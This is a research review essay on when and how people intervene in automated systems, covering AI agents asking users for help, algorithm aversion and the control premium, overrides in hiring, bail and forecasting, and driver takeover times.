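If an agent could predict when its user was about to step in, it could ask at that moment and otherwise continue. Guo and colleagues trained language models to make this prediction at every step. The model received the task history, a screenshot, a structured text description of the page and the agent's proposed next action. It then chose between asking the user and continuing.

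The researchers left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict, and divided the remaining records into 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. They report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points. Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, predicted 23.9% of steps correctly before training and 85.3% after, and the smaller LLaVA 8B rose from 18.3% to 81.7%.

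The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because users intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would be right at the other 214, which is also 85.3%. The published rates imply the following counts:

| Predictor | Steps correct, of 251 | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 60 | 34 | About 187 |
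| Gemma after training | 214 | 8 | 8 |
| Always "no intervention" | 214 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 171 | 16 | 59 |

Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. Training mainly made it predict fewer, and it then missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Half of the interventions it still predicted were correct, compared with about one in five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial Google model from 2025. Which model is better depends on the task. A user buying toothpaste might accept a few missed interventions in exchange for fewer questions, while a user whose agent can empty a bank account would probably prefer false alarms to missed interventions.

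Guo and colleagues recognise that accuracy alone is misleading, and add a score for timing. For each real intervention, it is

*σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) ÷ σ(1)*

where *c* is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it did not, *d* is the number of steps by which each false alarm came too early, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A perfect prediction scores 1. If the model also raised a false alarm two steps earlier, the score would fall to about 0.75. The trained Gemma averaged 0.303, only slightly more than the 0.293 of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no special training. (As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never predicted an intervention, but the published results give that model zero, so the researchers must have applied some further rule.)

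They also trained separate versions of LLaVA for the takeover, hands-on and collaborative users. Each version generally did best on its own group. However, the version trained on hands-on users predicted takeover users' behaviour better than the takeover version did, because the takeover data contained only 11 interventions.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded programming sessions. They found that an agent told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to beat one told to repeat them in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

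### Testing the predictions with live users

Guo and colleagues built their prediction models into PlowPilot, a new version of the CowPilot browser extension. CowPilot let users check each step, while PlowPilot prompted them for help only when the models predicted that they would intervene. The same agent carried out the tasks in both versions.

Sixteen people tried PlowPilot and rated it on six seven-point questions, such as how much of the work they had to do, how much control they felt they had and whether the agent followed their preferences. Their ratings averaged 36.8% better than CowPilot's. Guo and colleagues describe this as an increase in usefulness, although the figure combines all six questions. When people were asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, the average rating rose from 4.05 for CowPilot to 5.25 for PlowPilot.

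The comparison was not a randomised experiment. Only four of the original 20 participants came back for the second round, and people who had liked the first agent may have been more willing to return. The other 12 had never used CowPilot, so they could not compare the two agents. The researchers combined both groups because a statistical test found no significant difference between them, but a test with only four people in one group can easily miss a real difference. For two of the six questions, they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so the difference could still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

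PlowPilot interrupted people less, which could have improved its ratings even if its questions had come at random moments. To find out whether timing mattered, the researchers would have needed a third version that asked just as often but didn't use predictions to choose when.

Fewer questions could also create a new problem, because users who rely on the agent to ask may stop watching it. If the agent then fails to ask when they would have wanted to step in, they may not notice the mistake, so the ratings cannot show whether this happened.

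### When a session goes wrong

Noticing that an agent has gone wrong helps little if the user does not know what to tell it next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Anthropic's earlier study looked instead at experience with the tool. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can still count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script has to enforce and spots the case it gets wrong.

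Anthropic looked separately at sessions that had hit trouble, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. It compared people doing similar work of similar value in the same month. A success counted as verified if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Novices at least partly succeeded in 60%, compared with 80% or 81% for users rated intermediate or higher.

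Novices were also more likely to give up, abandoning 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. The largest difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the task, so users do not seem to need deep expertise to get an agent back on course.

However, the link between expertise and recovery may be partly circular. Claude based its expertise ratings on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. A user who steers a session out of trouble will therefore tend to look like an expert. An independent measure of expertise, such as a test before the session, would separate expertise from recovery.

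Experts got their results while letting the agent do more per prompt, typically 12 actions compared with five for novices. Users overall made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert can leave most of the steps to the agent and still recognise that the result is wrong, as the accountant does when the script mishandles a transaction at the end of the month.

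## Why do people want a say, and do their overrides improve the result?

A driver who takes the wheel may believe that she will drive better than the car, or she may simply value being in control. These motives are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because a driver who overrates her own skill acts just like one who enjoys deciding. Evidence that overrides make results worse weakens the case for taking over to get a better result, but it doesn't count against wanting control for its own sake.

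### What people pay to keep control

Economists have separated the motives by measuring how much money people give up to stay in control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants previewed logic questions from two quizzes, one for themselves and one for an anonymous partner, and estimated the chance that each question would be answered correctly. They then made a series of bets, each time choosing whether to win $20 if they answered a particular question of their own correctly or if their partner correctly answered one of theirs.

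Suppose a participant thinks she has a 50% chance of success and her partner has a 55% chance. A bet on herself is then worth $10 on average, and a bet on her partner $11. If she still bets on herself, she gives up $1 on average, by her own estimates, to have the money depend on her. Overconfidence cannot explain this choice, because her 50% estimate already includes any overconfidence in her ability.

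Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the decisions. Had they cared only about money, they would have done so in 56.4%, going by their own estimates. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

People varied widely around the average. In the working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that over 80% of participants behaved as if they had a fixed price for control, betting on themselves whenever the expected cost was below it. The most common price was zero, but more than a quarter would pay something, and a few preferred to depend on their partner.

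Participants might also have bet on themselves because they knew less about their partner and disliked the uncertainty. To test this, the researchers gave some participants extra information, such as the partner's score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. They found little evidence that this lowered the price people would pay.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, more directly measured how much people value the right to decide. One person in each pair could keep control of a project or delegate it to her partner, and stated in advance the minimum effort the partner would have to make for her to delegate. At exactly that effort, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive to her. Each option also amounted to a gamble with known odds. The researchers later showed her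 the two gambles with no decision right attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her.

Participants would delegate only in exchange for a gamble worth 16.7% more to them, on average, than the one they got by keeping control. If they had cared only about the money, the two gambles would have been worth the same to them. For example, someone whose own project was worth 100 points to her would hand it over only for a gamble worth about 117. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

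The wish for control was less widespread in the quiz experiment, where the most common price for it was zero. This may be because the quiz partner made no decisions for anyone, so betting on him meant giving up less control. Owens and colleagues also suspect that their own figure is too low, because participants could see both of their estimates when they chose, which made a costly bet look foolish.

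In both experiments, people who gave up control had to rely on another person, so neither experiment shows what people would pay to keep control rather than give it to a machine.

### A little control over an algorithm

Research on "algorithm aversion" comes closer to answering that question. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which introduced the term, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then choose the human even when they have seen the algorithm do better.

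A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output. Participants predicted how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could rely on a statistical model that used the same facts, and they knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned participants a larger bonus.

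Most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own before they started. The researchers varied how far people who chose the model could depart from it:

| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose it, laboratory study (288 people) | Chose it, online study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
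| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

The amount by which people were allowed to adjust the forecast made almost no difference. Moving a forecast by two percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, and people with that allowance moved it by only 1.33 on average. Accuracy seems an unlikely reason to insist on so small a correction, although some participants may not have realized how little it could achieve. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome and cared little about how much they had.

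*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers a slightly different explanation, that people want to have helped produce the result. An adjustment of two percentiles would be enough to satisfy that wish.

People seem to want a say over other people's forecasts as well as a model's. In a further experiment, some participants could use another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. The increase was similar in both cases, although people trusted the model more to begin with. This makes it more plausible that the control premium would also appear with software.

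### Why adjustable forecasts were more accurate

In both studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not. The gain came from more people using the model, not from the adjustments they made.

A third study, with 818 people online, shows this more clearly because the researchers assigned each person a method in the first round. People who had to use the model's estimates unchanged did significantly better than those who could change them freely. They also did slightly better than those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

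In the second round people chose their own method. The average errors were:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so limited adjustments did no measurable harm. Free adjustments did some harm, and ignoring the model did the most.

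A rough calculation shows how much uptake can outweigh. Take these errors together with the uptake in the laboratory study. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use a model that they can adjust by up to 10, it is 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5. People's adjustments could raise the model's error to almost 22 before the advantage disappeared. (The figures come from different studies, and people chose their own methods, so this is only an illustration.)

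Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also seems to have improved people's opinion of it. Of those who could adjust them in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. But the people who could not adjust the forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had not learned how bad they were at forecasting.

### When uptake rises and accuracy falls

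The case for allowing adjustments depends on what people would do otherwise. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task, but its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between recommendations from the model and from another person. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

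Some participants delegated the forecast completely. Others received the recommendation already filled in and could change it freely before submitting.

| | Full delegation | Person may adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | About 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted forecasts, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The people who could adjust the algorithm's recommendations were more willing to use it, more confident and slightly less accurate. They changed 63% of the recommendations. Spread over those changes, the extra error averages about one percentile each. That loss is small, but greater use of the algorithm did not offset it, because the people who avoided the algorithm got an equally good recommendation from somebody else. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who avoided the algorithm relied on their own forecasts, which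 were much worse. The two sets of results are compatible. Adjustments tended to reduce accuracy in both, but greater use of the algorithm improved accuracy only in Dietvorst's experiments.

Participants also handled large errors worse than small ones, which led Sele and Chugunova to conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake". The researchers counted a recommendation as a large error if it missed by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these recommendations and 64% of the others, and their changes were smaller for the large errors (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

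That is true of this experiment, though the participants had little chance of doing better. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, so large errors usually involved students who had done far better or worse than those facts suggested, and nothing on the screen identified those students. The result is a reason for caution about reviewers who have only the information the system has. A reviewer who could call the student's teacher might do much better.

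Participants in both groups still wanted human oversight. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average. Sele and Chugunova point out that participants may not have known that oversight could reduce accuracy, or may have thought it was worth the loss.

### Later tests of the effect

The basic finding about uptake has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested it again in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study of 280 people. The right to adjust again made people more willing to use a model. Showing them how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect, so explanation does not seem to substitute for control. An earlier replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly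 confirmed the benefit of control over the outcome and raised doubts about how reliably it can be reproduced.

The broader claim that people dislike algorithms has less support. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Sele and Chugunova report that 88% did in one of the experiments.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that both patterns are real. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. The size of the effect depended strongly on the context and on how researchers set up the comparison. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more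 capable than a person and the task needs no personal touch, as in forecasting sales.

The participants in Zurich preferred the algorithm and liked it even more when they could make the final decision, so overriding a system is not a sign of disliking it.

### Four tests in real organisations

Laboratory participants have no experience of the task and know only what the experimenter tells them. Managers, judges and planners have experience and outside knowledge, so their overrides are a better test of whether stepping in improves the result.

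Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs with high turnover. The researchers counted it as an exception when a manager hired a lower-graded applicant, such as a yellow, while a higher-graded one in the same pool went without a job. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

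Some of those exceptions may still have been wise, since the comparison shows only that managers who often overruled the test did worse overall. The managers might also have been looking for qualities other than staying power, but where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output.

Bail decisions are harder to assess because when a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved on release. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so stricter and more lenient judges see similar defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

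They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would have hidden this minority, and a ban on overrides would have lost the improvements they made.

In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of automated ordering decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The loss came from established products, while overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing.

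The most favourable evidence for overrides comes from demand forecasting. In many supply-chain companies, software predicts how much of each product customers will order, and planners then adjust the figure by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies. The comparison is unusually clean because one can check both the software's figure and the planner's against later sales.

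In three of the four companies, planners' adjustments improved forecast accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

### What the helpful overrides have in common

The clearest pattern is that people helped when they knew something relevant that the system did not. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, but a merchant may know how similar products sold or why customers are asking for this one. A planner may know that a supermarket will run a promotion next month. The judges who beat the algorithm were also more likely than other judges to use relevant information it lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

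This would explain why large adjustments did better than small ones. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has a reason, while one who raises it by 3% may only be tinkering, which adds noise to a forecast that was already about as good as the data allowed.

It also limits the advice that the student forecasts can support. Dietvorst and colleagues found that capping adjustments kept people close to the model and so improved their results. At the four supply-chain companies, a tight cap would have blocked the most useful adjustments and allowed the harmful ones. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a cap may not help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm does not. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its staff have such information before deciding how far they may depart from the software.

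Expertise doesn't guarantee that an override will improve the result. Logg and colleagues found that experts relied less on algorithmic advice than other people did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert who has learned from much the same facts as the algorithm may be more confident than a layperson but know little that the algorithm doesn't. In Anthropic's session data, expert programmers seemed to do better with coding agents, but they could check the code by running it.

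Planners may also have done comparatively well because they learn within weeks or months how much the company sold. A hiring manager never sees how the rejected green applicant would have performed, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done. Someone whose overrides are no better than random can therefore go on making them for years without finding out. But none of the four studies tested this explanation directly.

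Users who override an AI agent often have the best possible information, because they are correcting it about their own wishes. The web users who cared about the brand of toothpaste were very unlikely to be wrong about which one they wanted, and the same is true of the programmer who forgot to mention the company's old database. So findings about judges and hiring managers are a poor guide to such cases.

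### When people do not override enough

Most of these studies measure the harm from stepping in too often, but reviewers can also accept too many of a system's errors. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that prison inmates will reoffend, and staff either confirm or change its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that an inmate will reoffend prove correct.

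These two figures suggest that the human step changes very little. They do not show by themselves that staff should disagree more. When few people reoffend, even a useful warning will be wrong most of the time, and staff can improve on it only if they can tell which warnings are false. The same paper describes two experiments modelled on the system, in which wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before forming their own judgment.

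The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, which amounts to a veto, while others also had to supply the right one, as in an override. Those who had to supply corrections were more likely to accept wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who were enthusiastic about it.

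A company that sees few overrides may conclude that its software is reliable, when its staff accept the output only because that is less work than overriding it.

### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human control can reply that each of these studies measures overrides against a single outcome, such as sales, length of employment or misconduct before trial, and that people also want a say for other reasons. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law review article on why people resist algorithms, begins its list of reasons with agency and control.

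The reply is strongest where people decide for themselves. Someone who knowingly gives up a tenth of her expected winnings so that they depend on her own answers has not obviously made a mistake. Owens and colleagues distinguish this from losing money through overconfidence, which leaves a person worse off by her own standards. By the same reasoning, a Tesla driver who switches off the automation to enjoy a mountain road gets what she wanted, as long as she endangers nobody else.

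The case for letting people override a system is weaker when someone else bears the consequences. When a hiring manager overrules the test because he likes to rely on his instincts, the new hire leaves sooner and a better applicant goes without a job. When a court overrides the system, a defendant can lose his freedom. The control premium measures how much of their own money people will give up for control, which doesn't entitle them to give up other people's money or freedom.

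Fairness can be a good reason to override. If a risk score penalizes a defendant for something he could not help, a judge might accept a less accurate decision to reach a fairer one. But overrides can also make a system less fair. If most judges depart from the algorithm more or less at random, two people with the same record may be treated differently because they had different judges. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the best judges improved on both the algorithm's fairness and its accuracy, so fairness and accuracy need not conflict.

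People affected by a decision may also want someone responsible for it who can explain it, listen to objections and answer for mistakes. European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions partly for this reason. A reviewer can do some of these things without improving the average forecast, but she needs enough time and information to form her own view, and the authority to act on it. If she confirms almost every output because she has no means of judging it, she can be blamed for a bad decision that she could not have prevented.

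## What does interrupting an automated task cost?

"Interruption" can mean that a person halts a machine, that a machine halts a person's work with a question, or that a supervisor leaves other work to check on the machine. Strictly speaking, only the first interrupts an automated task, but the other two matter because people who supervise machines usually have work of their own.

| Event | Example | Main practical costs |
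|---|---|---|
| A person halts a machine | A programmer stops an agent halfway through a change | Lost progress, a half-finished state, a restart, delays elsewhere |
| A machine halts a person's work | An agent asks an accountant to approve a command | Time to answer and to find her place again; an idle agent until she does answer |
| A supervisor leaves other work to check | A designer breaks off an email to see whether a video is ready | Repeated switching, and mistakes that go unnoticed between checks |

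### Stopping a machine partway

Some tasks can stop at any point. A download that halts at 60% can usually resume later from the part already saved. But if a bank's software takes $500 out of one account and halts before adding it to another, the money is in neither account. Only the states before and after the transfer are safe, so database designers group such steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes entirely.

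A car that stops halfway through overtaking a lorry is left in the oncoming lane, so whoever is driving must either finish the manoeuvre or drop back. Some drivers in the JARI simulator stepped in as the car moved into that lane, when a button that simply stopped the car could have made matters worse.

A database can automatically undo a change that is interrupted partway, but AI agents often do similar work without that protection. If a user stops an agent after it has renamed a function in 12 of 30 files, the program no longer runs. The user then has to let the agent finish, undo the 12 edits, or make the other 18 herself.

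Stopping an automated task can waste work even when it does no other harm. For example, if someone stops a 40-minute job at a random moment and it has no checkpoints, the job has to start again and loses 20 minutes of work on average. Saving a checkpoint every five minutes would reduce the average loss to 2.5 minutes, because the job would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint.

Checkpoints also take time. If each takes 30 seconds to save, the seven in this job add 3.5 minutes to every run, even if nobody stops it. They save 17.5 minutes when somebody stops the run, so they are worth having only if people stop more than one run in five. Saving a checkpoint is often much faster than that, which makes checkpoints worthwhile even if people stop fewer runs.

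These calculations assume that the lost work was worth keeping. If an agent began editing the wrong files in minute 12 and the user notices in minute 18, the checkpoint from minute 15 already contains the mistake. She has to go back to the one from minute 10 and loses two minutes of good work. Letting the job run to the end would have wasted another 22 minutes.

Halting one process can also delay others. Herrmann gives the example of a company that puts an order on hold until a court has settled a precedent, although other deliveries depend on the decision. He places such interventions at the top of his scale of mental effort, because the person has to foresee effects on processes she may not be looking at. (He derived the scale from a theory of how people plan actions, not from experiments.)

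After a complete shutdown, operators also have to restart the process. Herrmann claims that this discourages people from pressing an emergency stop, but did not measure the effect. A researcher could test the claim by giving operators the same process, one that might be going wrong, with a restart that takes either ten seconds or ten minutes, and counting how many press the button in each case.

### Forgetting to restore the automation

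Some of the harm from stepping in can come long after the reason for it has passed. The truck drivers who switch off emergency braking at a motorway entrance may need it off for only half a minute. If one of them forgets to switch it back on and drives for another four hours, he goes without its protection for about 480 times as long as he intended.

Rare lapses can account for nearly all of the risk. If the driver forgets to switch the assistant back on one time in 20, he drives unprotected for an average of 12.5 minutes each time he switches it off, and 12 of those minutes come from the one lapse. These figures are illustrative, since Herrmann says that drivers occasionally forget but not how often.

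Drivers can easily forget to turn emergency braking back on because nothing reminds them. A truck handles the same with emergency braking off until the driver needs it, whereas a driver who leaves the handbrake on notices within a few metres. If the interruption ended automatically, the driver would not have to remember to end it.

### How long a takeover takes

Unlike someone who stops a download, a driver who switches off the automation has to take over the task. Researchers usually measure this demand on the driver as takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Deliberate input usually means turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

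Across 520 cases from the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in that time. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, examined the causes of such differences. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, when they had already taken over once in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

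Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, make this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* and add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In one study without time pressure, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. The slowest may not have needed that long, since a driver who knows there is no hurry can finish reading a paragraph first. Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton (2018) report in *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* that drivers in non-urgent situations changed between automated and manual control about 30% faster on the road than in the simulator.

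Liang and colleagues recommend that a car should allow the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer:

*time budget = takeover time + buffer*

Across the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the suggested buffer averaged 6 seconds. Most of the buffer is therefore for dealing with traffic after the driver has responded. A much longer warning is not necessarily better, because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

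Some cars give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two vehicles in situations their automation could not handle. When the vehicles drifted out of their lane, one issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before crossing the line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the warning would have had about a fifth of the time that drivers take on average to take over.

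Nearly all of these measurements start with a takeover request from the car. A driver who steps in on her own initiative gets no request, so the figures leave out the time she needs to notice that something is wrong. They are therefore a better measure of responding to a request than of overriding the system. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* notes that there had been little research on the quality of non-urgent takeovers that drivers start themselves.

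### Why a fast takeover may not be a good one

A short takeover time shows only that the driver acted quickly. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time take over quickly but poorly, because they overreact. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake, which meets the usual definition of a takeover, but could do nothing more to prevent a collision.

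*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from ordinary roads to examine what happens after a driver steps in. The cars had partial automation, and the drivers usually intervened without being asked to. From 16,446 recorded takeovers by 364 drivers, the researchers selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, which excluded takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

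They measured the danger by the time to collision:

*time to collision = gap to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed*

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Where the gap was still closing, the conflict typically took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter of these conflicts had not resolved after five seconds.

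Many of these drivers probably took over because the gap was closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if they had not, so the decline in time to collision does not show that taking over made them less safe. Part of the decline also comes from the gap shrinking before the driver brakes. A car that is 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a time to collision of five seconds. After one second without braking, the gap is 24 metres and the time to collision is four seconds.

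The time to collision starts to rise again only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, by more than

*closing speed² ÷ gap*

In the example, this is 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2 metres per second squared at first, and 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5 after the lost second. A driver who needs that second to work out what is happening therefore has less room and has to brake harder.

Evidence is mixed on whether keeping drivers better informed improves takeovers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites studies in which drivers who understood the situation better did not always take over faster or more safely. Mental stress did make takeovers worse, so a display that gives a busy driver more to read could also make them worse.

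### When the machine asks a question

Responding to a prompt from an automated system may take only a few seconds, but the person then has to return to what she was doing. The delay before she resumes is called resumption lag. For example, an accountant is checking invoice 214 against a bank statement when her agent prompts her for permission to open a folder. She approves the request in five seconds and then spends 15 seconds working out which invoice she had reached, so the interruption takes 20 seconds in total.

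The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton explained this delay in 2002 with a theory called memory for goals. A goal such as "check invoice 214" has a level of activation, roughly how readily it comes to mind. When a person turns to another task, that activation fades and the new task's goals interfere with the old one. To resume, she has to make the old goal the most active again, which is easier if she rehearsed it before switching or sees something that reminds her of it. The delay should therefore be shorter if she can note the invoice number before answering, or if it is still highlighted when she returns, and longer if the interruption is long.

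*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) found that a robot's questions did little measurable harm. In the experiment, thirty students memorised ten words, walked to one of four stations at a pace set by a metronome, and wrote the words down there. A robot had to bring a pen of the right colour for the station, so on the way it asked where the student was going. Each student did one round without questions and 15 with questions that varied in wording, timing and the distance from which the robot asked. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which always brought the right pen, whatever the student answered.

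The students recalled 75% of the words when the robot asked no questions and between 75% and 76% when it did. The paper also reports an accuracy score of about 52%, which is inconsistent with the recall figure given how the paper defines accuracy, but the questions hardly changed that score either. The only significant loss was in the share of written words that were correct, which fell from 97.9% to 95.7% when the robot asked from five metres away. Yet the students rated the robot as less helpful in the rounds with questions, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from five metres or asked the open question "What station are you going to?".

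The experiment is a weak test of resumption lag. Unlike the accountant, the students had no place in their task to lose, and Mannem and colleagues measured what they remembered, not how long they took to get back to work. The round without questions always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. The description of the procedure also suggests that the robot joined only after that round, which would make it unclear which teammate the students' ratings for that round referred to.

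Timing had a clearer effect in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018). Forty-two people built wooden structures, with breaks, while a robot repeatedly came in and asked for help with its own structure. It asked a third of them at random moments. For the others, either software analysing the robot's camera images or a human operator watching the video chose when it would ask.

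| Who or what chose the moment | Requests made during building | Median delay before the person began to help | Median rating for timing and consideration, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 41% | 48 seconds | 4 |
| Software | 32% | 21 seconds | 7 |
| Human operator | 4% | 12 seconds | 9 |

The delays cover only the times when the robot arrived while the person was building, and the difference between the chance and software groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups. They could ignore the robot for up to two minutes, and seem to have protected their own work by doing so.

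But better timing did not necessarily get the robot help sooner. When it found somebody busy, the robot with a human operator waited almost three minutes on average before asking, compared with 17 seconds for the robot that asked at random. Banerjee and colleagues do not count this wait as wasted time, because the robot could have looked for somebody else to ask. An AI agent that needs its only user's approval cannot ask anyone else, so a question that takes five seconds to answer can delay the job for an hour if the user is at lunch.

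### When the person keeps checking

Users who leave an agent to work alone may still have to interrupt themselves to check on it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. The title refers to waits of several seconds to several minutes. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents regularly. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one of them had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media.

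Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent. It points out decisions that the agent has made without instructions and answers questions without disturbing its work. Sixteen employees made either short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without:

| | Agent alone | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
| Median length of wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
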